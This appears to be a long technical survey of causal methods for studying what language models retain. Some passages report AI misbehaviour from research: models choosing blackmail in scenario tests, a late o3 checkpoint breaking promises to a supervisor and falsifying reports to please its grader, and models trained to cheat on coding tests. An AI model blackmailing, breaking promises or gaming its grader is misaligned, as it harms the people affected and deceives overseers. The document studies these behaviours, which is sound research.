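An evaluator can also insert a sentence into a model's reasoning and see whether the model then acts differently. The result depends on where the sentence comes from. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, studied scenarios in which a model might blackmail someone or expose private information. They inserted sentences that expressed doubt, ethical concerns or other reasons to hold back. They wrote some by hand and took others from another model's reasoning or from a different run of the same model. They got a fourth kind by having the model continue its reasoning from the insertion point many times and picking continuations with the intended meaning.

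The first three kinds had average effects close to zero. The resampled sentences had much larger effects, and those with some meanings eliminated the blackmail entirely. Models often ignored the foreign sentences or soon contradicted them. In the blackmail scenario, models ignored a handwritten sentence 25% of the time in the reasoning right after the insertion, compared with 11% for a resampled one.

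A handwritten edit that has no effect is weak evidence that the reasoning doesn't matter. But resampling can change more than the evaluator means to test. What the model writes next depends on the text so far, regardless of who wrote it, so the larger effect of resampled sentences must come from their content. They fit the surrounding argument, and they may also include details that the handwritten ones lack, such as a specific alternative plan. To measure the effect of doubt alone, an evaluator would have to compare resampled sentences that differ only in doubt.

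Resampling also handles content that reappears after it is deleted. If an evaluator deletes "so it's on Thursday" from the assistant's reasoning but leaves the user's message, the assistant may write it again. Macar and colleagues count how many times they have to intervene before the content stops reappearing, and measure the effect on the answer. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them had almost no effect on whether the model chose blackmail. Statements of a plan were harder to remove, and removing them had a larger effect.

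Reasoning can carry information without stating it. In another experiment, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B answered multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". For each of 40 questions on which the hint was effective, the researchers chose a piece of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They copied its opening sentences into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue 100 times. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence.

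Part of that rise would probably occur without any hint, because the researchers selected reasoning that ended in the hinted answer. A useful comparison would be reasoning from unhinted runs that reached the same answer. Even so, the experiment illustrates why searching the reasoning for the word "Thursday" isn't enough, since "I'll send a reminder on Wednesday, the day before" also reveals the day.

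### Numbers that nobody writes down

*On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can hold a fact that is in none of these texts. The researchers asked 17 models to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without revealing it. The conversation continued with an acknowledgement that the model had chosen one, and then a question such as "Is the number you're thinking of 4?" They repeated this 200 times for each number.

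If the model has settled on a number x before the question, it will answer "yes" only when the question names x. The chance of a "yes" to number i is then the chance that x is i, and these chances have to add up to 1:

Σᵢ P(yes | "Is it i?") = Σᵢ P(x = i) = 1

For 11 of the 17 models, the total was 0.05 or less, so they answered "no" to almost every number. Three models had totals near 1, including one version of GPT-4o at 1.09. But a model that answers "yes" at random 10% of the time would also have a total of 1. The same GPT-4o had a total of 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and 0.08 when it was 1 to 20, so it hadn't settled on a number either.

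A Transformer computes its cached state from the text, and randomness enters only when the software samples a token. If the acknowledgement is the same each time and doesn't contain the number, the cached state can't encode 4 in one run and 7 in the next. At best, the text could lead the model to the same number every time. The model would then pass the test by reconstructing the number from the text, not by storing a free choice.

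In a second game, the model had to think of an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing it with others, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. A run failed when none of the 60 possible objects fitted all the answers. GPT-4o completed 13.5% of its runs. Huang and colleagues then supplied the true rankings of the objects, the name of the object, or both:

| | Object not given | Object given at every step |
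|---|---|---|
| Rankings not given | 13.5% | 21% |
| Rankings given | 3% | 27.5% |

They conclude that the main difficulty is remembering an object that isn't written down. Naming the object helped, particularly when the prompt also included the rankings. But with both in the prompt, GPT-4o had nothing left to remember and still failed 72.5% of its runs. An error rate of 0.5% per question would be enough to produce that failure rate if every error led to a contradiction. Much of the failure therefore comes from the length of the game and the comparisons themselves.

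Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Completion*, tested how well models update a running total without writing down intermediate steps. In a typical question, Alice has 10 points, wins 5, loses 3 and wins another 7, and the model has to give her final score (19). In a comparison of open models, average accuracy was 95.7% with one update and 15.1% with seven. Arithmetic mistakes don't explain the fall, since a model that got each step right 95.7% of the time would get seven in a row right about 74% of the time.

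Two controls support the view that accumulation is the hard part. Most models did much better when each gain was followed by an equal loss, and accuracy was 98% when the updates assigned a new colour, location or status instead of changing a number. These results don't show that the models maintain a running total in the easier cases, because both controls allow shortcuts. A model can solve the first by repeating the starting number and the second by finding the latest assignment.

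When the models could reason in writing, nearly all of them scored 93% or more. The total was then in the text, where they could read it back, so a test that allows written reasoning no longer measures what a model retains without writing it down.

### What stays in the cache

The cache matters for memory ablation because the cached state of later tokens includes information from earlier ones. Suppose the software blocks access to the user's message but keeps the cached state of everything after it. The network computed that state while the message was still visible, so the state may still contain information from the message.

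Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Positions Are Not Facts*, measured how much survives in this way. One of their 600 cases gives the creator of a comic-book character as Mike Mignola, who works for Dark Horse Comics, and later changes the creator to Andrew Stanton, who works for Pixar. The model then has to say who employed the creator according to the earlier records. The researchers hid the outdated record in the cache, either leaving the later states alone or recomputing them with the record hidden:

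| Model | Record visible | Record hidden | Record hidden, later states recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 88% | 74% | 33% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 86% | 80% | 60% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97% | 82% | 45% |

Recomputation lowered accuracy by another 20 to 41 percentage points. Moving the existing states closer together to close the gap left by the record changed accuracy by about one point at most. The loss therefore came from the content of the later states, not their positions.

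The last column is the baseline for any claim of retention, because in 520 of the 600 cases the right answer still appeared somewhere in the remaining text, and the models could sometimes pick it without the missing link. Only the difference between the last two columns is evidence that the later states carried extra information. That information sometimes hurt performance, since both Qwen models answered questions about the current facts better, by 7 and 12 points, when the states were recomputed.

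Evaluators who edit prompts as text usually avoid this problem. *KV-LTM* requires the preceding text to be identical before a cache is reused, so a system that follows this rule recomputes everything after an edited message. The problem arises when software prunes or masks the cache directly, or restores one from an earlier session.

Two caches of the same text may differ slightly depending on how the software computed them. *Stage-Replay Divergence Follows the KV Cache* (2026) examined 24 cases in which a model continued the same text differently depending on whether it had processed the text in one pass or step by step. Swapping the caches swapped the continuations in all 24 cases, in both directions. In eight control cases where the continuations had been the same, the swap changed nothing. The 24 were selected, sensitive cases, but they show that a transplanted cache can determine what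 a model writes while the text stays the same.

### Transplanting state between histories

Transplanting activations can also separate state that a model only carries forward from state it can rebuild by reading the text. *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) uses counting as its main example. Suppose one text contains 30 copies of the letter "a" and another contains 40. Their last ten items are identical, and no token in either text records the total. Dai and Fan replaced the model's activations at the last eight to twelve items of one text with those from the other, in most layers, without changing the text. They then added more items and asked the model for the count.

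A model that reads 30 items, has its activations replaced with those from after 40 items, and then reads five more should answer 45 if the replaced activations carry the count, and 35 if it relies on the text. The answer matched the transplanted count exactly in 10 of 13 cases for gpt-oss-20b, 9 of 20 for gemma-4-26b and 7 of 18 for gpt-oss-120b. Sham edits, and transplants from a text with the same count, changed nothing. Exact transfer worked in only about half of the cases overall, but in those cases neither the text nor a lucky guess plausibly explains the answer.

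Dai and Fan applied the same edit to gemma-4-26b after it had read a series of swaps between objects. When the model answered immediately, its answers moved toward the other history on 28% to 59% of questions, depending on the condition, compared with 13% to 39% after a sham edit. This is weaker evidence than the counts. The model could still read the text, since it correctly reported the swap that differed between the histories in all 48 cases. When allowed to reason first, it went back over the written swaps and undid the edit's effect in 38 of 39 cases.

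The transplanted state thus affected the model's immediate answers but had little effect once the model reasoned. The model can reconstruct the swaps from the text because each one names its objects, so it can write down the new positions as it goes. When it counts identical letters, nothing in the text distinguishes one letter from the next, so it can't tie a partial count to a particular letter. Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning on and off, and the median change in how far they could count was zero.

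Here, a state "can be rebuilt" only if this model can rebuild it under these conditions, even though a short computer program could easily count the letters. The evaluator therefore has to test the model with and without reasoning before concluding that a state is only carried.

An evaluator could prepare two conversations about the appointment that end in the same ten turns of small talk. The first opens with a message moving the appointment to Thursday, and the second with a message moving it to Friday. The evaluator then hides the opening message in the first conversation and replaces the cached state of its small talk with the cached state from the second. If the assistant answers "Friday", the day came from the cached state, because the remaining text is the same in both conversations.

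### From surviving removal to retention

Suppose an evaluator deletes the user's message, the assistant still gives the right day for an appointment, and the evaluator concludes that the assistant retained the day in its note. This conclusion assumes that the day wasn't stored anywhere else, that the remaining text didn't reveal it, that the assistant did better than guessing, and that its answer depends on the note. The following invented results come from 200 conversations per condition. The appointment moves from Tuesday to each of the other four working days equally often, and the software recomputes the cache after every edit.

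| What the evaluator leaves in place | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Message, note, reasoning and later text | 96% |
| Note, reasoning and later text | 94% |
| Reasoning and later text | 71% |
| Later text only | 43% |
| Nothing that bears on the day | 26% |
| Note only | 92% |

Removing the message barely lowers accuracy, from 96% to 94%. Accuracy is still 71% after the evaluator also removes the note, so the first premise is false. The assistant's reasoning also indicates the day, because it mentions when to send a reminder. Removing the reasoning as well lowers accuracy to 43%, which is still above chance because some users later turn down lunch on the day of the appointment, so the second premise is false too. Accuracy falls to 26%, about what guessing among four days would give, only when the evaluator also replaces those users' messages with neutral ones.

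The evaluator can now test the note by itself. Adding only the note raises accuracy from 26% to 92%, a gain of 66 points, whereas deleting it from the full set of carriers (without the message) lowers accuracy by only 23 points. The figures differ because the other carriers can partly replace the note.

To test the fourth premise further, the evaluator changes only the day in the note. If the assistant is using that day, it should answer "Friday" when the note says "Appointment: Friday" about as often as it gave the correct day when the note was correct.

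If accuracy had stayed at 60% with nothing left that seemed relevant to the day, the evaluator would have to look for another source of information. The test question might contain a clue, the assistant might have checked a calendar, or the software might have restored an old cache.

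## Testing what the weights retain from training

An evaluator can delete a message or a note but cannot remove one page of training text from a model's weights. To find out what the weights retain from a particular text, the evaluator needs a comparable model that was not trained on that text. Because training one is expensive, much of the research on memorisation is about finding cheaper ways to make the comparison.

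### Why reciting a text is weak evidence

A model that recites a line from a famous speech may have learned it from any of thousands of pages that quote it. Removing one of those pages from the training data would probably not affect whether the model can recite the line.

In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could still complete texts verbatim after those texts were removed from the training data. They trained models with up to 2.8 billion weights, gave them the first 25 tokens of training documents, and recorded when a model produced the next 25 exactly. A model with 1.6 billion weights did so for 151,598 sequences. The researchers then deleted every exact copy of these sequences from the data and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed up to 40% of them.

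The researchers searched the data for a random sample of these surviving sequences and found near-duplicates of all of them. When they also deleted every passage that shared five consecutive tokens with a memorised sequence, about 1% survived, and a larger share of those were predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals.

Searching the training data for a text can therefore miss its source. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues created as many as 2,000 corrupted copies of a text too recent for the models to have seen. Even a model with half a billion weights could recite the original after training on copies in which about half the tokens were random.

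### Counterfactual memorisation

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, proposed a measure that separates the effect of one document from everything else a model has read:

mem(x) = E[M(x) | trained with x] − E[M(x) | trained without x]

M(x) is the model's performance on document x, measured as the share of the document's tokens that the model predicts correctly from the preceding ones. E is the average over many training runs, each on a different random part of the data.

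Suppose models trained on a page containing a widely quoted line score 0.90 on that line, and models trained without the page score 0.85. The page's counterfactual memorisation is the difference, only 0.05, because the other models learned the line elsewhere. For a line that appears on a single page, the scores might be 0.90 and 0.20, a difference of 0.70. A recitation test could not distinguish the two lines, since models trained on the pages score 0.90 on both.

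For each of three datasets, Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents. Each document was in the training data for about 100 models and left out for about 300, so the same 400 models could be used to score every document in the dataset. Comparing just two models that differ in one document would not be enough, because chance differences between training runs would hide the document's effect.

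A news report written in capital letters scored 0.65, while an article about stock options, one of many generated automatically from the same template, scored 0.04. Among documents with near-duplicates, those with more near-duplicates tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.39). This follows from the method, because if five documents contain the same passage, a model trained without one of them still has a 68% chance of having seen at least one of the other four (1 − 0.75⁴).

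A low score therefore doesn't show that a model can't reproduce a text. It also doesn't show that the text is common, because the hardest documents scored low too. Even models trained on those documents failed to learn them. An evaluator should report both averages as well as the difference between them. When a text has near-duplicates, it also helps to measure how other documents affect performance on it, as *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) did for every pair of texts in a training set.

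Despite its name, this measure is an interventional average in Pearl's terms. It describes what models trained in the same way tend to memorise, but a particular model may have memorised a text that most of the others did not.

### Estimating memorisation from one training run

Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, avoid retraining with a method from economics called difference-in-differences. It uses checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that developers save during training. The evaluator measures performance on a batch of texts just before the model trains on it and again at a later checkpoint, and does the same for texts that the model never trains on:

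memorisation = (after − before, trained texts) − (after − before, untrained texts)

Suppose accuracy rises from 40% to 46% on the batch and from 38% to 41% on the untrained texts. The estimate is 6 − 3 = 3 percentage points. Comparing the two groups only after training would give 5 points, but the groups already differed by 2 points before the model trained on the batch.

The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without training on the batch, the model's performance on it would have changed by the same amount as its performance on the untrained texts. Suppose the batch is mostly computer code, the untrained texts are mostly news, and the model goes on to train on a lot of other code. The model will then improve faster on the batch than on the untrained texts even if it never trains on the batch, and the estimate of memorisation will wrongly include the difference. Assigning texts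 to the two groups at random prevents this on average. The method also assumes that training on a batch has no effect before it happens.

Lesci and colleagues applied the method to Pythia, a family of eight open models ranging from 70 million to 12 billion weights. Larger models memorised more and for longer, while the smallest showed no lasting memorisation. By the end of the first pass through the data, many batches no longer had a statistically significant effect, and the most recent batches had the largest effects.

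These estimates describe a particular model, but only for groups of texts. Each group covered about a million texts, of which the researchers sampled 100. If the model had memorised one password perfectly and nothing else in the group, the average would hardly change.

Later work has tried to produce estimates for individual texts with less computation. *TRAP* (2026) shows that a single pair of models from one random split of the data gives an estimate that is right on average but noisy. Instead of training a model without the text, *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the existing model's prediction error on unseen texts that are about equally common. Computation remains a constraint even for smaller training jobs. Because of it, *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) left out each training example only five times, and it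 acknowledges that this may make its estimates unreliable.

### Inserting texts at random

Another approach is to plan the experiment before training. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into the training data of models with 1 or 8 billion weights. They randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, with fewer texts at the higher counts. In ordinary data, a sentence that appears often may also be simple, so it is hard to tell whether repetition or simplicity helped the model learn it. Random assignment keeps the number of copies from depending on how simple a text is, and the texts with zero copies show how well a model does on them without having seen them.

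The same number of copies had less effect in a corpus of 500 billion tokens than in one of 100 billion. Models didn't memorise texts that appeared only in the first quarter of training, but texts that appeared only in the last quarter left a stronger trace than texts spread over the whole run. This agrees with the recency effect in Pythia, so either result is less likely to be an artifact of its method.

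Putting many experiments into one training run saves money, but the experiments could interfere with one another. Wei and colleagues therefore trained three more models, each with only one category of inserted text, and found that each behaved like the model trained on all three. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) also combines experiments in a single run, including a repeat of Liu and colleagues' removal test with 1,000 memorised sequences.

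How much a model seemed to have memorised depended on how it was tested. When the training data included 16 copies of a biography, the larger model trained on the smaller corpus could almost always supply a missing detail if the prompt contained the rest of the biography, but it did much worse when given only the person's name. With inserted chats, models chose the right description of a user from ten options about as often as they would by guessing. When they had to choose the username that matched a description, the best result was 34%.

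### Intervening on how often something occurs

Differences between corpora can confound estimates of how many examples a model needs to learn something. If researchers train many models on different corpora and compare their performance with how often the relevant examples occurred, the corpora with few examples may also differ in other ways that make them easier or harder to learn from.

Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks*, studied what models retain from training by using artificial languages. A probabilistic automaton, which is a set of states connected by arrows, generates the strings of each language. It repeatedly picks an arrow at random according to fixed probabilities, writes the arrow's symbol and moves to the next state, until it stops. Because the researchers know the true probabilities, they can measure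 a model's error separately for each symbol or state.

For the correlational curves, they drew ordinary corpora from many automata and counted how often the target occurred. For the causal curves, they fixed that count in advance for each automaton. Their algorithm computes how likely every state is to lead to a given number of further occurrences, then weights each random step so that the corpus contains exactly the required total.

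An invented example shows how the two curves can go in opposite directions. Suppose half of all automata are easy to learn and half are hard, and the easy ones seldom produce the target symbol:

| | 50 occurrences | 250 occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| Error on easy automata | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Error on hard automata | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Share of ordinary corpora from easy automata | 90% | 10% |
| Average error, ordinary corpora | 0.15 | 0.36 |
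| Average error, count set by the researcher | 0.35 | 0.22 |

More occurrences reduce the error on both easy and hard automata. Across ordinary corpora, the average error still rises with the number of occurrences, because most corpora with 250 occurrences come from hard automata. Setting the number of occurrences directly keeps the mix at half easy and half hard automata.

Snæbjarnarson and colleagues tested a large random sample of automata with 50 states. When they set how often a symbol occurred, the error fell as the count rose. In ordinary corpora, the error first rose, peaked at around 250 occurrences and then fell. Their explanation for the rise is that automata that naturally produce few occurrences are easier to learn. In another experiment, they kept one arrangement of states and arrows and varied only the probabilities. The error curves still differed for most of the states they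 examined, and for some states they differed by about a factor of ten when occurrences were rare.

The intervention leaves the mix of automata unchanged, but if the target symbol lies on a loop, a corpus with more occurrences will also tend to have longer strings. The method also needs an exact count of the target. In natural language, researchers would first have to decide what counts as an example of, say, irony, and their labels would contain mistakes. The experiment is evidence that correlational learning curves can mislead, but weaker evidence that they mislead by a similar amount for ordinary language models.

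### Does unlearning remove a fact or hide it?

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer has certain information, such as someone's personal data. The usual standard of success is a model retrained without that data, but models that Liu and colleagues retrained this way could still recite many of the removed sequences. Removing a fact without damaging related ones is also difficult. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Salehjahromi, Zadegan and colleagues (2026) compare memory research on brains and language models and conclude that nobody has yet demonstrated this with high precision in either.

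A model that stops giving the right answer may have lost the information, or it may have learned not to express it. One way to find out is to train the model on some of the removed facts and test it on the others. Suppose a developer teaches a model the home towns of 200 invented people and then applies an unlearning method. An evaluator picks 100 of the people at random, retrains the model on their home towns, and asks about the other 100 with four options per question. The results might be:

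| Model | Later training | Right answers about the other 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 92% |
| After unlearning | None | 26% |
| After unlearning | First 100 home towns | 78% |
| Never taught any of the home towns | First 100 home towns | 28% |

The third row shows that most of the information was still in the weights, since the later training didn't include it. The fourth row rules out the possibility that the first 100 answers let the model guess the others, for example because most of the people came from the same region. The evaluator could also retrain the unlearned model on unrelated facts in the same format. If that also restored the home towns, almost any further training would undo the unlearning.

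If facts return after retraining, that doesn't show that a user could have got them out by prompting alone, which matters if outsiders can't retrain the model. It also doesn't show that every fact survived, or where in the network the information was. If the facts don't return, they may be gone, or this retraining may have been too weak to recover them. A developer who plans to publish the weights should therefore try several kinds of retraining, because anyone who downloads the model can do the same.

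### Teaching a model what its grader wants

Training can also be used to intervene on what a model believes. In reinforcement learning, a grader, often an automated program, scores the model's outputs. The model might learn to do what its developers intend, or whatever it thinks the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, nobody can tell from the outputs which of these the model has learned.

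Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, measure reward-seeking by changing what a model believes about its grader. They train the model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, that describe what the grader rewards but not how AI models behave. They don't put these claims in the prompt because the model might disbelieve them or recognise that it is being tested.

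Teaching the model only about the grader gave ambiguous results. If the grader rewards a certain coding style, the model may infer that users like it too and adopt it for their sake. The researchers therefore set the grader against someone else. One copy of the model learns that the grader wants style *f* and users want the opposite, and another copy learns the reverse. The measure is

Δ = logit R(grader wants *f*, users don't) − logit R(users want *f*, grader doesn't)

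where R is how often the model uses style *f* and the logit is the log-odds of that rate. A positive value means that the model sides with the grader.

The main experiment used four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. The researchers tested three harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. They compared every pair among the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and invented EU laws. This required 36 retrained copies of each checkpoint. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model sided with the grader more at later checkpoints, while the gaps between the other parties changed much less.

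They then tested honesty. The documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, which it needed to complete the task. It broke the promise at these rates:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
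|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap also widened in log-odds, from 0.7 to 4.2, so it isn't an artefact of the percentage scale. In a second test, where the model could falsify a report, the late checkpoint again responded much more strongly to what it had learned about the grader.

To check the method, the researchers trained separate versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right party, but on three of four sets of tasks the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained in a way that led them to cheat on coding tests. On short Python tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader for one coding style was 86 percentage points for the cheating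 version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For the other model, Kimi K2.5, the gap was 15 points for the cheating version and 2 for the original.

### What else the training changed

Retraining on millions of tokens is a much less precise intervention than editing a sentence, and it had some visible side effects. Some retrained models produced garbled text, and the researchers discarded those runs. At the early checkpoint, both sets of honesty documents lowered the rate of broken promises well below its level before retraining. The researchers suspect that the documents made honesty more prominent regardless of which party wanted it.

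The design controls for some of these effects. In both conditions, one party wants honesty and the other wants the task finished, and only the parties' roles differ. General damage or a greater emphasis on honesty should therefore affect both copies similarly, and either seems unlikely to produce a 78-point difference.

If the documents about the grader were more convincing than those about the other parties, the model would seem to favour the grader. Højmark and colleagues argue that this can't explain a change between checkpoints, since all of them trained on the same documents. But a later checkpoint might learn the documents better or recall them more often, which would enlarge an existing preference. The comparisons without the grader only partly test this, because their gaps were small and left little to enlarge. The researchers examined this and several other explanations and found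 that none adequately accounted for the trend.

They did not broadly compare the models' responses to unrelated prompts before and after retraining, which would show whether the documents had changed anything else. They also note that the models don't always recall the documents during a task, so a small gap may mean that the model didn't recall the grader's preference, rather than that recalling it would have made no difference.

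The design also always changes two beliefs together. Whenever the grader wants honesty, the leadership wants the task finished, so the gap measures only the grader's influence minus the leadership's. Adding the two conditions in which both parties want the same thing would complete the factorial design and separate the two influences. The existing results do show that the grader's wishes influenced the late checkpoint more than the leadership's did in these tests, provided that retraining made the two copies differ in their beliefs about those wishes and in little else.

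## Interventions on a model's internal activations

A probe can find the day of an appointment in a model's activations even if the model doesn't use it. To test whether the model uses it, the evaluator runs the prompt as usual up to a chosen layer, replaces some of the activations there, and lets the later layers compute the answer from the altered state. The prompt stays the same, so apart from sampling noise, any change in the answer comes from the edit.

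### Removing a component

The simplest edit removes the contribution of one component, such as a neuron, a whole layer or an attention head (a unit that carries information from one position in the text to another). The later layers still need a number to work with, so the evaluator has to put something in place of the component's output. Suppose a component outputs 4 when the appointment is on Tuesday and 6 when it is on Thursday, and the two days are equally common:

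| Method | What replaces the output | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zero | 0 |
| Mean ablation | The average over many prompts | 5 |
| Resample ablation | The output for another prompt, picked at random | 4 or 6 |
| Counterfactual ablation | The output for a matched, neutral prompt | The output for "My appointment has moved to another day" |

The first three remove the information about the day, but they can also do other damage. The later layers may never have received a 0 from this component and may respond erratically, or they might treat a 5 as Wednesday. Resampling uses only values that occur naturally, but half the time it inserts the wrong day.

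Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the loss of information deletion and the insertion of misleading information spoofing. To measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible, they replace the component's output with the constant that does the least damage:

a* = argminₐ E[L(M(X; a), M(X))]

M(X) is the model's normal prediction for prompt X, M(X; a) is its prediction with the component fixed at a, and L measures how far apart the two predictions are. Any method that chooses the replacement without regard to the prompt does at least as much damage on average as the best constant, because the average damage over several constants can't be lower than the damage from the best one. Any damage beyond that minimum must therefore come from spoofing.

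Ablating a component can do much more damage than the loss of its information explains. When GPT-2 small was tested on identifying the indirect object of a sentence, replacing a component's output with the least damaging constant did, for the median component, 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as using the mean. It did 89% as much as counterfactual ablation, but that method requires someone to write a neutral version of every prompt. A large drop in performance after zero ablation is therefore weak evidence that a component carried much information.

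### Erasing and flipping a concept

A network may spread one piece of information over thousands of neurons, each of which also does other work. Evaluators therefore often edit directions in activation space instead. To erase a concept by projection, they train a linear classifier to predict it from the activations and remove the component of the activations along the classifier's direction. They then train a new classifier on what is left and repeat the process until no linear classifier does much better than guessing. If w₁ to wₘ are the resulting directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, the edited state is

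h_erased = h − Σᵢ (wᵢ · h) wᵢ

Elazar and colleagues used this procedure to remove grammatical information from BERT. Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, extended it to flip a concept to its alternative. Their method, AlterRep, keeps the components along the concept's directions but reverses the sign of any that indicate the value being replaced. If a component of +1.5 means "inside the clause", erasing it gives 0 and flipping it gives −1.5. To strengthen the edit, the researchers also multiplied the result by 4, which gives −6.

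The researchers applied AlterRep to sentences such as "The skater the officers love is happy". The verb "is" agrees with "skater" because it is outside the relative clause "the officers love". They hid the verb and edited the model's internal state at that position to indicate that the verb was inside the clause. A model that uses this information as English grammar requires should then be more likely to predict "are", which agrees with "officers". To keep the edited directions from encoding number, they had trained the classifiers only on sentences with past-tense verbs that have the same form in the singular and plural.

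Every layer of the BERT models contained information about clause boundaries, but only edits to the middle layers changed the verb in the way grammar predicts. In the standard-sized BERT, directions learned from one kind of relative clause also worked on other kinds. The edits produced a particular error that the researchers had predicted, which is better evidence that the model uses this information than a general fall in accuracy would be.

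### Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

An interchange intervention copies part of a network's state from one run into another. Suppose a prompt puts an appointment on Thursday and a flight on Saturday, and asks the assistant how many days after the appointment the flight leaves. The answer is two. A second prompt puts the appointment on Monday and the flight on Tuesday, so the answer is one. The evaluator copies the state thought to hold the appointment's day from the second run into the first. If that state does hold the day, the first run's answer should change to five, the number of days from Monday to Saturday. Five is not the correct answer to either prompt, so copying a finished answer would not produce it. The transplants of cached state between texts of different lengths work in the same way.

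Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, turn this into a test of a complete hypothesis about what a network computes. The evaluator writes the hypothesis as a structural causal model, matches each variable to a part of the network, and makes the same swaps in both the causal model and the network.

Their example is a task with two pairs of shapes. The answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The proposed algorithm first works out whether the first pair matches (Y₁), then whether the second does (Y₂), and finally whether Y₁ and Y₂ are equal:

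| Run | First pair | Second pair | Y₁ | Y₂ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Pentagon, pentagon | Triangle, square | True | False | False |
| Source | Square, pentagon | Triangle, triangle | False | True | False |
| Base with Y₂ from the source | Pentagon, pentagon | Triangle, square | True | True | True |

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. It needs a baseline because many swaps should leave the answer unchanged. If each shape is drawn at random from three, a pair matches one time in three, so two runs agree on whether the second pair matches in (1/3)² + (2/3)² = 5/9 of cases. An evaluator who edited an irrelevant part of a perfect network would still score 56%. Reporting accuracy separately for swaps that should change the answer avoids this problem.

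Ablation can show that a component matters. Causal abstraction also tests a claim about what the component contributes and how the parts fit together, by comparing the network with a proposed algorithm under the same interventions, including swaps of several variables at once. The algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network over the interventions tested if the two always agree, and an approximate one if they agree on, for example, 90% of swaps.

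In a trained network, Y₁ and Y₂ rarely occupy separate neurons. Distributed alignment search, described by Geiger and colleagues, therefore learns a rotation of the activation space. It keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the rotation until swapping certain coordinates produces the answers the algorithm predicts. The evaluator then measures accuracy on new swaps.

### Completeness and selectivity

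An edit to a concept can fail in two ways. It may leave some of the old value in place, or it may change something else. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, call an edit complete if it fully changes the target and selective if it leaves other properties alone. Selectivity is thus minimality for activations. They score both from 0 to 1 and define reliability as the harmonic mean:

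R = 2CS / (C + S)

Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, so an edit with completeness of 0.9 and selectivity of 0.5 has a reliability of 0.9 / 1.4, or about 0.64. The ordinary average would be 0.70. The difference is greater for an edit that does nothing, which has a selectivity of 1 and a completeness of 0. Its reliability is 0, while its ordinary average would be 0.5.

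Canby and colleagues measured the scores with separate "validation" probes, trained on data not used to design the edits. The probe for the target property should predict the new value with certainty after a flip, and give every value equal probability after an erasure. The probe for another property should make the same prediction as before the edit.

They compared six methods on BERT, using sentences such as "The boy with the keys locks the door". The target was whether the subject ("boy") was singular or plural, and the property to preserve was the number of the other noun ("keys"). These are the results for the final layer, with each method at its most reliable setting:

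| Method | Type | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear flip | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Nonlinear flip | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Nonlinear flip | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Nonlinear flip | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Linear erasure | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear erasure | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

Every method eventually became less selective as its edits got stronger. No method was reliable in every layer. The nonlinear flips did best in layers 1 to 9 and AlterRep in layers 10 to 12.

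AlterRep and INLP used the same classifiers, so the gap between them comes from AlterRep flipping the concept while INLP erases it. Canby and colleagues suggest that erasure creates a state that matches no real input, such as an English noun that is neither singular nor plural. The validation probes were not trained on such states, so part of erasure's low score may reflect probe error rather than information left behind. More reliable edits also tended to affect BERT's choice of verb more. An evaluator who finds no effect should therefore check how completely the edit changed the concept before concluding that the model does not use it.

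### Features that respond to ungrammatical sentences

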